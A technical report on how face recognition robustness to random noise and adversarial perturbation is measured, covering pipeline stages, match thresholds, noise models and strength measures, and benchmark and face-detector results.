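# Measuring how well face recognition withstands noise and adversarial perturbation: metrics and baselines

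## From photograph to match decision, and where noise enters

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of face images to check or establish who a person is. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to compare a traveller with a passport photograph, and police forces use it to search stored portraits. The first systems, in the 1960s, needed an operator to mark the pupils and the corners of the eyes before a computer could compare two faces. Neural networks now do the whole job, and they do it very well on reasonably clean photographs. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports accuracy above 99.8% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of test photographs.

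Cameras in daily use seldom deliver photographs that good. Sensors add noise, software compresses the image, and some people deliberately alter pictures to make the system fail. Buyers and regulators therefore want a figure for how well a system withstands these changes, and they often get a claim like "the system is 95% accurate under noise". Following one photograph through the system shows how little that claim establishes about security.

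### From pixels to a score

da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, a critique of the technology, gives the sizes involved in a typical case. The system starts with a surveillance frame of about 2 million pixel values, finds five facial points in it, cuts out a face of 112×112 (12,544) pixels, turns that into 512 numbers, and ends with a single score. Noise can interfere at every step.

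Noise enters at capture, because the sensor records some random error along with the light. The grid of pixel values that the camera passes on therefore already differs from the scene. XAIface's *Progress Report on Implementation of Evaluation Metrics and Protocols*, from a research project on explaining face recognition, lists compression, denoising and resizing among the further changes made before recognition starts.

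In the next step, detection, a separate neural network scans the image and returns a box around each likely face, with a confidence value. If noise pushes that value below the detector's cut-off, there is no box and no comparison, which engineers call a failure to acquire. A detector may also box something that is not a face, or a face too blurred for anyone to recognize, and the next network will still process it, as Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*. Testers sometimes make the software continue after detection fails, as Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) did in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* so that every degraded image would yield a score. Their error rates therefore contain no failures to acquire, and some of the scores may come from badly located faces.

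Many detectors also estimate landmarks, usually the two eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. Alignment software then rotates, scales and crops the face to put these points in fixed positions. If noise shifts an estimated landmark by a few pixels, the software tilts or rescales the entire crop, and the recognizer receives a slightly misaligned face. These stages before the recognizer can strongly affect its accuracy. Kilany and Mahfouz cite a gain from 98.87% to 99.63% for FaceNet, an earlier recognizer, from adding alignment. XAIface reports that ArcFace, a widely used recognizer, went from 98.37% to 99.49% on a test pairing frontal with profile views when a newer detector replaced the old one. Each change removed about two thirds of the remaining errors.

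The same step also resizes the face to the recognizer's input format, often 112×112 pixels. Shrinking a large face averages neighbouring pixels, which removes some fine-grained noise. Enlarging a small face spreads the noise into blotches. The same noise therefore alters the recognizer's input differently depending on whether a tester adds it to the original photograph or to the finished crop.

The recognizer turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that allows faces to be compared. In Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, the list has 512 entries, and training pulls embeddings of the same person together while pushing those of different people apart. The method scales all embeddings to the same length, so only their direction counts. Comparison is then a matter of the angle between two embeddings x and y, which cosine similarity expresses:

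s(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Finally, the system declares a match if the score reaches a threshold.

That threshold has no natural value. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system built on ArcFace embeddings, declares a match above 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which also uses ArcFace and looks for missing persons in crowds, has a threshold of 0.72, which its developers picked on 200 test pairs. These thresholds correspond to angles of about 70 and 44 degrees between embeddings. A pair scoring 0.5 would count as the same person in the first system and as two people in the second. The two networks may not produce scores on quite the same scale, and even a single network's scale changes with conditions. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) argue in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* that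 a threshold fits only the way of preparing images used to calibrate it. A system that is 95% accurate at one threshold may be much less accurate at another.

### Two tasks and two errors

Verification compares a face with one claimed identity, while identification searches for it in a gallery of many people. *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022) describes the usual search procedure, in which the system computes the face's similarity to every gallery entry and selects the entry with the highest score. If that score clears the threshold, the system returns that entry's identity; otherwise, it returns "not recognized".

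Both tasks involve comparing pairs of images. A genuine pair shows the same person twice, and an impostor pair shows two different people. A false non-match occurs when the system fails to match a genuine pair, and a false match occurs when it matches an impostor pair. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so operators usually specify their operating point by the false match rate (FMR), the share of impostor pairs that the system matches.

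The harm each error does depends on where the system is used. On a phone, a false non-match makes the owner try again or type a passcode, while a false match gives a stranger access to the owner's messages and payments. At a border gate, a false match lets someone through on another person's passport, while a false non-match sends an honest traveller to an officer. An occasional false non-match is tolerable there, but if poor lighting causes one for every twenty travellers, the queue becomes a problem.

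In a watchlist search, a false non-match lets a wanted person pass undetected, while a false match puts an innocent person under suspicion. The risk of a false match grows with the size of the gallery. Drishti is designed for up to 50,000 embeddings. At an FMR of one in 100,000, searching a gallery of that size for people who are not in it would produce, on average, one false match every two searches. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) dates the first known wrongful arrest connected with face recognition to 2020 and notes that police searches often start from low-quality surveillance images. Cuellar and colleagues cite the Innocence Project, which counts at least seven confirmed misidentifications, six of them of Black people.

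Noise can cause both false non-matches and false matches. Shi and Jain (2019), in *Probabilistic Face Embeddings*, took one good photograph of each person in Labeled Faces in the Wild and degraded it step by step with Gaussian noise, blur or an occluding patch. As degradation increased, the similarity between each degraded photograph and its original fell towards 0, while the similarity between degraded photographs of different people rose towards 1. Both errors can therefore come with scores that look confident. Deng and colleagues, in their work on unrecognizable faces, offer an explanation: embeddings of ruined images gather in one region, whoever the person is and whatever ruined the image. This region is far from the embeddings of clean photographs of the same people.

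Cuellar and colleagues found a different pattern when only one image in each comparison was degraded. They searched for degraded synthetic faces in a gallery of 167 clean ones. False non-matches rose with blur and low resolution, as expected, but false matches were most frequent near the original quality and became rarer as the images got worse. This is because badly degraded faces resemble one another, and the clean gallery contained none. Low contrast and excessive brightness were exceptions and could produce many false matches. The experiment did not include random pixel noise, so it is evidence about blur and resolution. Still, it shows that adding noise to one image of each pair may measure something quite different from adding it to both.

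### Noise, degradation and intent

"Noise" in a test report can refer to disturbances with very different causes. Noise in the strict sense is random and comes from the sensor or the transmission. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) traces Gaussian noise to hot sensors and poor light, and salt-and-pepper noise (isolated pixels turned black or white) to errors in analog-to-digital conversion. Other degradation is structured, such as blur from a badly focused lens, smearing from a moving subject, and artefacts from JPEG compression. An adversarial perturbation is a pixel change deliberately computed to make the recognizer err. It is typically too small for a person to notice, and adversarial tests cap its size with a perturbation budget.

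Results for random noise do not even carry over well to other kinds of degradation. In experiments by Laugros and colleagues, an ordinary image classifier kept 81% of its clean accuracy under Gaussian noise, 61% under defocus blur and more than 97% under JPEG compression. The images were of animals, so these figures don't give precise estimates for face recognition, but there is no reason to expect face recognizers to respond more uniformly to different kinds of degradation.

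The gap between random noise and adversarial perturbation is much wider. For a fixed reference photograph and threshold, a boundary separates the versions of the other photograph that match from those that don't. An adversary moves the photograph straight toward this boundary. Random noise moves it in a random direction, which in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions is almost parallel to any given boundary, so nearly all of the noise fails to bring the photograph closer to it.

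Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, put a number on this. Take a photograph that the system decides correctly, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each pixel value, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that get the wrong decision. If the boundary is flat, the distance from the clean photograph to the nearest error is

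d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the system be "95% accurate under noise" on this photograph, so that μ = 0.05. The nearest error is then 1.645σ away. A typical noisy copy is σ√n away, where n is the number of pixel values. A colour crop of 112×112 pixels has n = 37,632, which makes that distance about 194σ. The nearest error is some 118 times closer than the noise the system mostly survived. With σ at 10 grey levels out of 255 the noise would be plain to see, whereas the change that reaches the nearest error, spread evenly, would come to less than a tenth of a grey level per value.

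Reducing the error rate under noise barely increases the distance from the original photograph to the nearest error. If only one noisy copy in a million led to a wrong match decision, that distance would still be only about 4.75σ, some 40 times smaller than the distance to a typical noisy copy.

The calculation holds only for a single photograph, since a 95% average over many may combine some that never fail with a few that always do. It also assumes a flat boundary, while real boundaries are curved. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that the factor of roughly √n between random and adversarial perturbations still holds if the curvature is small enough, and Ford and colleagues found that most of their test images lay near the flat-boundary prediction. Both results are for general image classifiers. For a face recognizer, the factor of 118 is at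 best an order-of-magnitude estimate.

*Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020) provides limited evidence from faces. It describes a verifier trained to resist attack and reports the area under the ROC curve, where 1 means perfect separation of right from wrong identities and 0.5 means guessing. Uniform noise of up to 10 grey levels lowered the area from 0.978 to 0.965. A simulated intruder who tried 1,000 random patterns on a glasses-shaped patch and kept the most effective one lowered it only to 0.973. Random search therefore had little effect on this verifier, but the test doesn't show what an attacker who computes the pattern could achieve.

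Researchers disagree on whether robustness to noise and robustness to adversarial perturbation are related. Ford and colleagues regard adversarial errors and errors in noise as one phenomenon and expect reducing one to reduce the other. Laugros and colleagues, who used a wider set of disturbances including rotation and obstruction, found the two kinds of robustness independent. The dispute matters less than it seems for interpreting a noise test, because even by the formula of Ford and colleagues, a model can score excellently in noise and still make an error after a tiny change to the image.

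### What a security claim has to name

In this report, a security claim specifies a system, a disturbance or adversary, an operating point, and a bound on error. If there is an adversary, the claim must also describe it. *RobFR* (2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, requires testers to specify the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be dodging, which means making a person fail to match their own image, as a wanted man might try to do in front of a watchlist camera. It may instead be impersonation, which means making a person match someone else's image, as a thief might try to do to unlock a stolen phone. Protection against one does not guarantee protection against the other.

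Someone told only that "the system is 95% accurate under noise" cannot tell:

- which detector, alignment method and recognizer make up the system;
- what distribution the noise came from, how strong it was, and whether testers added it before or after alignment, to one image of each pair or to both;
- whether faces that the detector missed counted as errors or dropped out of the total;
- what "accurate" means, since a test with 95 impostor pairs and 5 genuine ones gives 95% to a system that never declares a match;
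- where the threshold stood, and whether testers set it on clean or on noisy images;
- whether the task was verification or identification, and with how large a gallery;
- how the same system did without noise, and how other systems did with it;
- whether anybody tried to deceive the system, with what aim and within what perturbation budget;
- how many trials there were, since 19 correct out of 20 is also 95%.

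## Noise distributions and how their strength is set

A noise test requires choosing a distribution for the random pixel changes, their strength, and the stage of the system at which to apply them. The choice of distribution and strength alone can change a recognizer's accuracy by 20 percentage points or more.

### Five kinds of random noise

In the formulas below, x is the clean value of a pixel, y is its noisy value, and z is a fresh random number from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Pixel values are on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and multiplying them by 255 gives the usual grey levels.

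Gaussian noise adds a normally distributed error to every value:

y = x + σz

Testers use Gaussian noise to imitate the electronic noise of a sensor. Its standard deviation, σ, sets its strength. About two thirds of the errors are smaller than σ in magnitude, and roughly one in twenty is larger than 2σ.

Uniform noise adds an error u that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −a and a:

y = x + u

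The closest physical counterpart of uniform noise is the rounding error a camera makes when it converts a continuous signal into whole grey levels. Uniform noise between −a and a changes each pixel by at most a and has a standard deviation of a/√3. The uniform noise of up to 10 grey levels that barely affected the attack-resistant verifier in the previous section therefore had a standard deviation of only 5.8.

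Shot noise comes from light itself. Photons arrive at random, so the number that a pixel collects varies from one exposure to the next even when nothing in the scene changes. If a white pixel collects λ photons on average, a pixel of clean value x collects λx on average, and the actual count k follows a Poisson distribution:

y = k/λ, with k ~ Poisson(λx)

The standard deviation is √(x/λ), so the error is larger in brighter pixels but smaller relative to their brightness. A dim scene corresponds to a small λ and therefore more noise.

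Speckle noise is proportional to brightness:

y = x + σxz

Speckle noise is modeled on the scattering of coherent waves, as in radar, ultrasound and laser images. Ordinary photographs contain little of it, so a good result on speckle is weak evidence that a system will withstand noise from an ordinary camera.

Salt-and-pepper noise, also called impulse noise, replaces a share p of the values with pure black or pure white and leaves the rest alone:

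y = 0 with probability p/2, 1 with probability p/2, and x otherwise

Faulty sensor elements and transmission errors produce salt-and-pepper noise. Software can corrupt a pixel's red, green and blue values together, which produces black and white dots, or separately, which produces coloured ones. The noise strength p may be the same in both cases.

The amount of noise added to a face can depend on its brightness. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 has a standard deviation of 20 grey levels on both a dark pixel (x = 0.1) and a bright one (x = 0.9). Between the same two pixels, the standard deviation rises from 10 to 31 grey levels for shot noise with λ = 60, and from 4 to 34 for speckle with σ = 0.15. A tester who uses the same shot noise or speckle setting for every face therefore adds more noise to a brightly lit face than to one in shadow.

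Noise can also push a pixel value below 0 or above 255. An image file can't store such values, so the software clips them to the nearest limit. In a black area, clipping removes every negative error. With σ = 25 grey levels, this halves the mean squared error there and raises the average brightness by about 10 levels. At σ = 97, even a mid-grey area loses much of its noise, because about 19% of its values are clipped to pure black or pure white. The σ in a test report is the strength the tester requested, and clipping may make the noise in the image weaker than that.

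### Noise in a real camera

A real sensor combines shot noise with electronic noise. In its unprocessed output, which photographers call RAW data, the variance of the noise is approximately

Var(y) = αx + β

The first term is shot noise, and β is the electronic noise that remains in darkness. Such noise is heteroscedastic, meaning its variance changes with brightness. Raising the camera's ISO setting amplifies both the signal and the noise, so α and β grow.

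The camera then processes the data, which changes the noise. Each sensor element usually measures only one colour, and the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring elements, which spreads a single error over several pixels. White balance multiplies the colour channels and their noise by different factors. Denoising smooths the image, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. After this processing, neighbouring pixels have correlated errors, whereas a tester who uses the five formulas above normally draws each error independently.

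Processing can reverse the way noise depends on brightness. Cameras lighten shadows with a tone curve of roughly x^(1/2.2), where x is the RAW brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The curve multiplies small errors by its slope, which is about 5.6 at x = 0.01 and 0.66 at x = 0.5. Shot noise at x = 0.01 is one-seventh as strong as at x = 0.5 in RAW data, but about 20% stronger after the tone curve. A tester who applies the Poisson formula to a finished photograph therefore adds the least noise to the shadows, the opposite of the pattern the camera produces.

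Some recent work on cameras adds noise to RAW data, before it is converted to an ordinary image. *SNIC* (2025) presents a dataset of noisy photographs made with heteroscedastic noise models, which were calibrated for sensors ranging from phones to professional cameras. The noise was added to RAW images shot at the lowest ISO setting, which were then converted to ordinary images. Tuning the models further made the noise more realistic, as judged by a measure of perceived similarity and by how a denoising network handled it. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) describes a benchmark that applies noise, blur and weather effects to RAW data, and notes that earlier robustness benchmarks mostly corrupt finished images.

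*SNIC* examines how realistic noise is, and *RAW-Adapter* tests object detection and image segmentation. Neither shows how well a face recognizer would perform. In all the face experiments below, testers added noise to finished photographs, so the results are indirect evidence of how well face recognition works with a camera in poor light.

### Stating the strength

The simplest measure of noise strength is the standard deviation, σ, in grey levels. Engineers also use the signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the power of the image by the power of the noise and so depends on both. With σ = 25, this ratio is 18 decibels (dB) for a flat area at grey level 200 but 6 dB for one at level 50.

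The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) removes this dependence by always using the highest possible value, 255, as the signal:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared pixel changes. A higher PSNR means less noise, and a gain of 6 dB means the typical error has halved. For Gaussian noise with σ = 25, the MSE is 625, which gives a PSNR of 20.2 dB before clipping.

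The strength of salt-and-pepper noise is usually given as p, the share of pixels hit. It can be compared with Gaussian noise through PSNR, which is computed from the mean squared error (MSE). Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25 levels has an MSE of 625. On a mid-grey image, each salt-and-pepper hit changes a pixel by 127.5 levels, a squared error of 16,256, so the noise has to hit 625/16,256 of the pixels, or about 3.8%, to reach the same MSE.

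The two images have the same PSNR but look very different. Gaussian noise changes nearly every pixel, by 20 levels on average, while salt-and-pepper noise turns about 480 of the 12,544 pixels (3.8%) in a 112×112 crop black or white. The same noise settings do not give equal PSNR on other images. On a pure black or pure white image, half of the pixels selected for salt-and-pepper noise keep their value and the other half change by 255 levels, which doubles the MSE.

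Many benchmarks replace these measures with severity levels from 1 to 5. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes this practice from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for general image classifiers. It lists the parameters for each level, so readers can work out how strong the levels are. The table gives the PSNR that each setting would produce on a mid-grey image before clipping.

| Noise | Parameter at levels 1 to 5 | PSNR at level 1 | PSNR at level 3 | PSNR at level 5 |
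|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | 21.9 dB | 14.9 dB | 8.4 dB |
| Shot | λ = 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 | 20.8 dB | 13.8 dB | 7.8 dB |
| Speckle | σ = 0.15, 0.2, 0.35, 0.45, 0.6 | 22.5 dB | 15.1 dB | 10.5 dB |
| Impulse | p = 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17, 0.27 | 21.2 dB | 16.5 dB | 11.7 dB |
| Salt-and-pepper | p = 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% | 46.0 dB | 36.0 dB | 29.0 dB |

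Different types of noise can differ in strength at the same level number. At level 5, shot noise has about two and a half times the mean squared error of impulse noise. Which noise is stronger also depends on the picture. At level 5, speckle is stronger than impulse noise on mid-grey, but weaker on a slightly darker area at 40% of full brightness (12.4 dB against 11.5 dB). If a recognizer performs better with speckle than with impulse noise at level 5, the result may simply reflect this difference in strength.

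The printed salt-and-pepper densities are probably wrong. A density of 0.01% would change about one pixel in a 112×112 crop, yet at this level the accuracy of SphereFace, an older recognizer, fell from 98.20% to 76.97%. The figures may be fractions, which would make the true range 1% to 50%. But level 1 would still change fewer values than the impulse noise at 3%, which left SphereFace at 91.30%. Some other detail of the software must differ from the description, and nobody could reproduce the salt-and-pepper test from the printed numbers.

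Whether a disturbance appears to matter can depend on the range of strengths tested. Joshi, Suau and colleagues (2021), in *Fair SA*, cite an earlier study by Grm and colleagues, which concluded that noise, blur and brightness greatly affect face verification while contrast has a limited effect. In Kang and colleagues' results, FaceNet's accuracy was still 96.85% at level 3 of contrast reduction but only 50.27%, no better than guessing, at level 5. Joshi and colleagues avoid this problem by increasing each disturbance in steps and plotting the result at each one, which shows where a system starts to fail.

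### Before or after the crop

A noise strength should also be reported with the point at which the noise is added, because resizing changes it. Suppose a system shrinks a face to half its width and height by averaging blocks of 2×2 pixels. The average of four independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, has a standard deviation of σ/√4, or σ/2. Gaussian noise added to the photograph with σ = 25 therefore reaches the recognizer with σ = 12.5, and the PSNR rises by 6 dB, from 20.2 to 26.2. If the tester adds the same noise after resizing, it reaches the recognizer with σ = 25.

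Shrinking a face after adding noise weakens the noise, and the effect is greater for larger faces. If the noise starts at σ = 25, shrinking the face from 448×448 to 112×112 pixels averages blocks of 4×4, which leaves σ = 6.25 and a PSNR of 32.2 dB. Two laboratories could both report "Gaussian noise, σ = 25" on the same photographs, yet the PSNR of the images given to the recognizer would differ by 12 dB if one added noise before shrinking and the other after.

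The amount of noise left also depends on the resizing method. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps only one pixel from each block, so the noise stays at full strength. Simple bilinear resizing mixes only the four pixels nearest to each sampling point, however large the reduction, so in the 4×4 case it would leave σ = 12.5, twice as much as full averaging.

Averaging also changes the character of some noise. With salt-and-pepper noise at 3.8%, 2×2 averaging turns rare black and white dots into fainter but more frequent blemishes. About 14.5% of the new pixels include at least one corrupted original pixel, usually with its contrast reduced to a quarter. A recognizer that handles faint blemishes well but isolated extreme values badly would do much better if the tester added the noise before resizing.

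Adding noise after the crop also keeps it from affecting face detection and landmark location. Kang and colleagues detected and aligned the clean faces before corrupting the images. Every recognizer they tested therefore received a well-aligned face, and missed detections could not affect the results of the 19 open models. Three commercial services, which did their own detection, found no face in many of the same noisy images.

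### How the choice of noise decides the winner

To build LFW-C, the main part of their benchmark, Kang and colleagues applied 20 corruptions at five levels each to the 6,000 pairs of Labeled Faces in the Wild. Five of the corruptions are the random noises in the table above. The others include blur, fog, snow, poor contrast, JPEG compression and objects that hide part of the face. A model's overall score is its unweighted average accuracy over all 100 combinations of corruption and level.

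The 19 models have similar accuracies on clean images, from 98.20% to 99.83%, but under salt-and-pepper noise they range from 59.54% to 88.90%. The table shows three of the models. Its last column gives averages calculated from the paper's separate results for each severity level, for a reason explained below.

| Condition | ArcFace | FaceNet | AdaFace, as summarized in the paper | AdaFace, mean of its five levels |
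|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.50% | 99.23% | 99.83% | – |
| Gaussian noise | 93.21% | 87.84% | 87.68% | 92.92% |
| Impulse noise | 94.65% | 89.02% | 90.27% | 94.66% |
| Shot noise | 93.02% | 84.80% | 86.70% | 91.18% |
| Speckle noise | 95.90% | 90.67% | 94.23% | 96.17% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 88.90% | 76.74% | 87.13% | 89.22% |
| Defocus blur | 88.31% | 94.30% | 87.34% | 91.71% |
| All 20 corruptions | 95.16% | 92.51% | 95.20% | 96.77% |

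According to the paper's summary, ArcFace beats AdaFace, a recognizer trained to account for image quality, on all five random noises. AdaFace still has the highest overall average, 0.04 points ahead of ArcFace. FaceNet, the oldest of the three, has the best result of all 19 models on defocus blur.

That lead depends on a weighting that has no particular justification. Random noise makes up 25% of the LFW-C score because five of the 20 corruptions are random noise, and two of those five, impulse and salt-and-pepper, are the same distribution under different names. ArcFace would come first if random noise made up 26% of the score, or if the score left out pixelation, one of the other 15 corruptions.

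AdaFace's summary figures do not match the rest of the paper. Each should be the mean of the results at five levels, as ArcFace's figures are. For Gaussian noise, AdaFace's five results average 92.92%, but the summary figure is 87.68%. The cause is unclear. If the results for each level are correct, AdaFace leads overall by 1.6 points, and ArcFace would overtake it only if random noise made up nearly 90% of the score. ArcFace would still lead on Gaussian and shot noise, and FaceNet would still do best on defocus blur.

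Noise strength can also reverse the models' order. AdaFace beats ArcFace on all five random noises at levels 1, 2 and 3 but loses on all five at level 5. With Gaussian noise at level 3 (σ of about 46 grey levels), AdaFace scores 98.02% and ArcFace 96.47%. At level 5 (σ of about 97), AdaFace drops to 75.65% and ArcFace to 81.22%. FaceNet's lead on defocus blur comes entirely from levels 4 and 5, since AdaFace does better at the three milder ones. For a door camera in decent light, the mild levels are probably the relevant ones, and a buyer who relied on an average over all five levels could choose the wrong product.

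Kang and colleagues' results cast doubt on their claim that ArcFace's strength under noise comes from its training method. A second model, trained with the same method but on a different network, scored 87.05% on Gaussian noise, six points below the first ArcFace model. Two other models with that second network, trained by rival methods, scored higher, at 89.23% and 88.70%. The ranking therefore applies to particular trained networks, and a buyer can't assume that another product "based on ArcFace" will do equally well.

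Disturbances can also change how systems rank on fairness. Joshi and colleagues compared four recognizers on about 20,000 celebrity photographs. They degraded one image of each pair in nine ways, of which only speckle was random noise, and measured how much the share of genuine pairs correctly matched differed between groups, such as people with and without pale skin. OpenFace had the smallest differences on clean photographs but the largest over the whole range of disturbances.

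### Whether robustness carries over

The choice of noise distribution matters because early evidence suggested that robustness to one kind of noise may not carry over to others. Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, trained general image classifiers on distorted pictures. The networks outperformed people on the distortion they had been trained on but did very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise did not make them robust to uniform noise, or the other way round, although both look like grain to a person.

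Results on LFW-C are more favourable, in that models that do well in one test tend to do well in another. Ranking its 19 models by accuracy under Gaussian noise gives much the same order as ranking them under salt-and-pepper noise, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 (1 would mean identical orders). Even between Gaussian noise and defocus blur, the correlation is about 0.8. This is partly because some models, such as SphereFace, are weak in every test. These correlations don't measure whether training against one noise protects against another, which is what Geirhos and colleagues tested.

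A similar rank does not guarantee a similar loss of accuracy. TopoFR and ShuffleNet-v2, two of the 19 models, are within 0.3 points of each other under Gaussian noise but 7 points apart under salt-and-pepper noise. A vendor who has tested only Gaussian noise can guess fairly well which of two quite different models will do better under another noise, but not how many errors either will make.

Restoring corrupted images before recognition helps with some corruptions and models but not others. Kang and colleagues passed the corrupted faces through GFPGAN, a network that restores damaged portraits, before recognition. Average accuracy over the 19 models rose on all five random noises, by 8.92 points for Gaussian and 20.67 for salt-and-pepper, but fell by 1.34 points on defocus blur. AdaFace, which was already among the best under noise, lost a little accuracy on all five random noises.

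It is uncertain whether any of this extends to real sensor noise. Kang and colleagues checked their ageing simulation against real photographs, but they offer no such comparison for noise. A camera's own processing is a good reason to doubt that the results would carry over unchanged. Testing this would require adding calibrated noise to RAW portraits, as *SNIC* did with its scenes, and then running the complete system from detection onward.

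## Counting faces that are missed or rejected

When noise keeps the detector from finding a face, the reported accuracy depends on how the tester counts the attempt. Suppose a system receives 1,000 noisy image pairs, rejects 500 and decides 475 of the other 500 correctly. Its accuracy is 95% if the tester drops the rejected pairs and 47.5% if the tester counts them as errors.

### Scoring a face detector

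A detector returns boxes, and testers normally compare them with boxes that people have drawn around the real faces. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

If a detector places a 100×100 box 20 pixels too far to the left, that box and the true box share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The tester counts a box as correct if its IoU reaches a chosen limit, often 0.5. At a limit of 0.75, the same box would count as two mistakes, a false detection and a missed face.

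Two rates follow from these counts:

precision = correct boxes / all boxes the detector drew

recall = real faces found / all real faces

If a detector draws 90 boxes in photographs containing 100 faces, and 81 of the boxes are correct, its precision is 90% and its recall is 81%. For face recognition, recall usually matters more, because a missed face never reaches the recognizer.

Both rates depend on the detector's confidence cut-off. Lowering it finds more faces but also produces more false boxes. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common version, from the COCO object detection benchmark, also averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

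AP is therefore not the share of faces the detector found. A detector that finds every face, but always with an IoU of 0.67, passes four of the ten limits and gets an AP of 40%. AP also covers the whole range of cut-offs, while an installed system uses only one. A buyer can't work out from AP how many people the system will miss.

### Failure to acquire

The failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) is closer to what a buyer needs. The glossary entry *failure to acquire rate fta*, from the biometrics company Innovatrics, applies the term to all recognition attempts in which the system obtains no image of adequate quality. The system may have missed the face, but the user may also have looked away, the software may have failed to extract features, or a quality check may have rejected the image.

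Failure to acquire (FTA) is separate from the errors a recognizer makes when it compares two faces. The international standard for biometric performance testing lists it apart from the false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR), according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting*. The standard does not cover deliberate attacks. Leaving failures to acquire out of the count can bias an evaluation, according to ID Tech Wire's *Failure to Acquire (FTA)*.

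The phrase "detection rate" causes further confusion because it can mean either the share of faces found or the share of noisy or manipulated inputs flagged. Suppose a vendor reports a 95% detection rate under attack. If the detector found 95% of the faces, then 95% of the manipulated images went on to the recognizer, which may have matched them wrongly. If a filter flagged 95% of the manipulated images, the system stopped nearly all of them. In the second case, the vendor must also report how many clean images the filter flagged, since a filter that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

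Kang and colleagues use "detection success rate" in a third sense. They write that light Gaussian noise reduced this rate to 82.2%, which matches the recognition accuracy of TopoFR, one of their open models, on faces that another program had already found. They then use "detect" in its ordinary sense when they report that Tencent's commercial service failed to detect a face in 48.9% of the images.

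### Commercial and academic detectors under noise

Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, tested the face detection services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Following ImageNet-C, they applied 15 corruptions at five severity levels to 66,662 photographs from four datasets. Three of the corruptions were Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, and the others included blur, weather and compression. With the originals, this made 5,066,312 images.

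Adience and UTKFace mostly contain photographs of a single face. MIAP contains whole scenes, sometimes with several people, and Casual Conversations consists of videos of actors, from which the testers took one frame each. None of the four datasets came with boxes around the faces, so Dooley and colleagues treated each service's output on the clean photograph as correct and counted an error whenever the service found a different number of faces in the corrupted version.

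The lowest error rate for any service on any dataset was 7%. On Casual Conversations, Amazon's service changed its face count in 29% of the images with Gaussian noise and 43% of those with zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly toward its subject.

A face count doesn't show errors that cancel out. If noise makes a service miss a real face and detect a lampshade as a face instead, the count stays the same. To check the method, Dooley and colleagues drew boxes by hand on 772 images and found a correlation of 0.91 between errors in the count and precision. The count therefore seems good enough for averages over many images, but the check covered only 1.2% of the photographs.

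Error rates varied with lighting, skin tone and age. On Casual Conversations, the error rate was 12.5% in dim light and 7.8% in bright light, and 9.7% for people with darker skin and 8.5% for people with lighter skin. Older people had higher error rates on every dataset. An average failure rate can therefore understate how often a system will reject people in particular groups, especially if the camera is in a dark place.

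A follow-up by Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?*, added three published detectors: MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face. It compared bounding boxes instead of counting faces. The table shows the results on Adience, averaged over all corruptions and levels.

| Detector | Mean precision on Adience |
|---|---|
| MogFace | 92.8% |
| Microsoft | 87.6% |
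| Google | 86.2% |
| Amazon | 82.5% |
| YOLO5Face | 71.7% |
| TinaFace | 54.9% |

MogFace and TinaFace were the top two models on the hardest part of WIDER FACE, a standard detection benchmark, yet they finished 38 points apart here, so a high rank on that benchmark did not guarantee robustness to corruption. The gap may partly reflect the versions tested, since the available TinaFace file lacked one component of the published design. Dooley and colleagues also suspect that MogFace's developers may have trained it on some of the test photographs, although the MogFace paper names only WIDER FACE as training data. On the whole scenes of MIAP, the three academic detectors scored between 70% and 77%, while the commercial services scored between 82% and 86%.

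The paper calls its measure "average precision", but it describes the average of the precision on each image, not the area under a curve. When the detector draws no box on an image, precision is 0 divided by 0, and Dooley and colleagues set it to 0. This is sensible for a robustness test, because skipping those images would give a perfect score to a detector that found almost no faces but was right about the few boxes it drew.

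*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) combined the group's two earlier studies, running all six detectors on all four datasets and averaging AP over the ten IoU limits. The hardest corruption varied by dataset. On Adience it was a form of random noise for five of the six detectors. On Casual Conversations and MIAP it was zoom blur for all six, and on UTKFace it was elastic distortion, which stretches small parts of the image, for four. Testing with random noise alone would have missed the hardest corruption for every detector on two of the four datasets.

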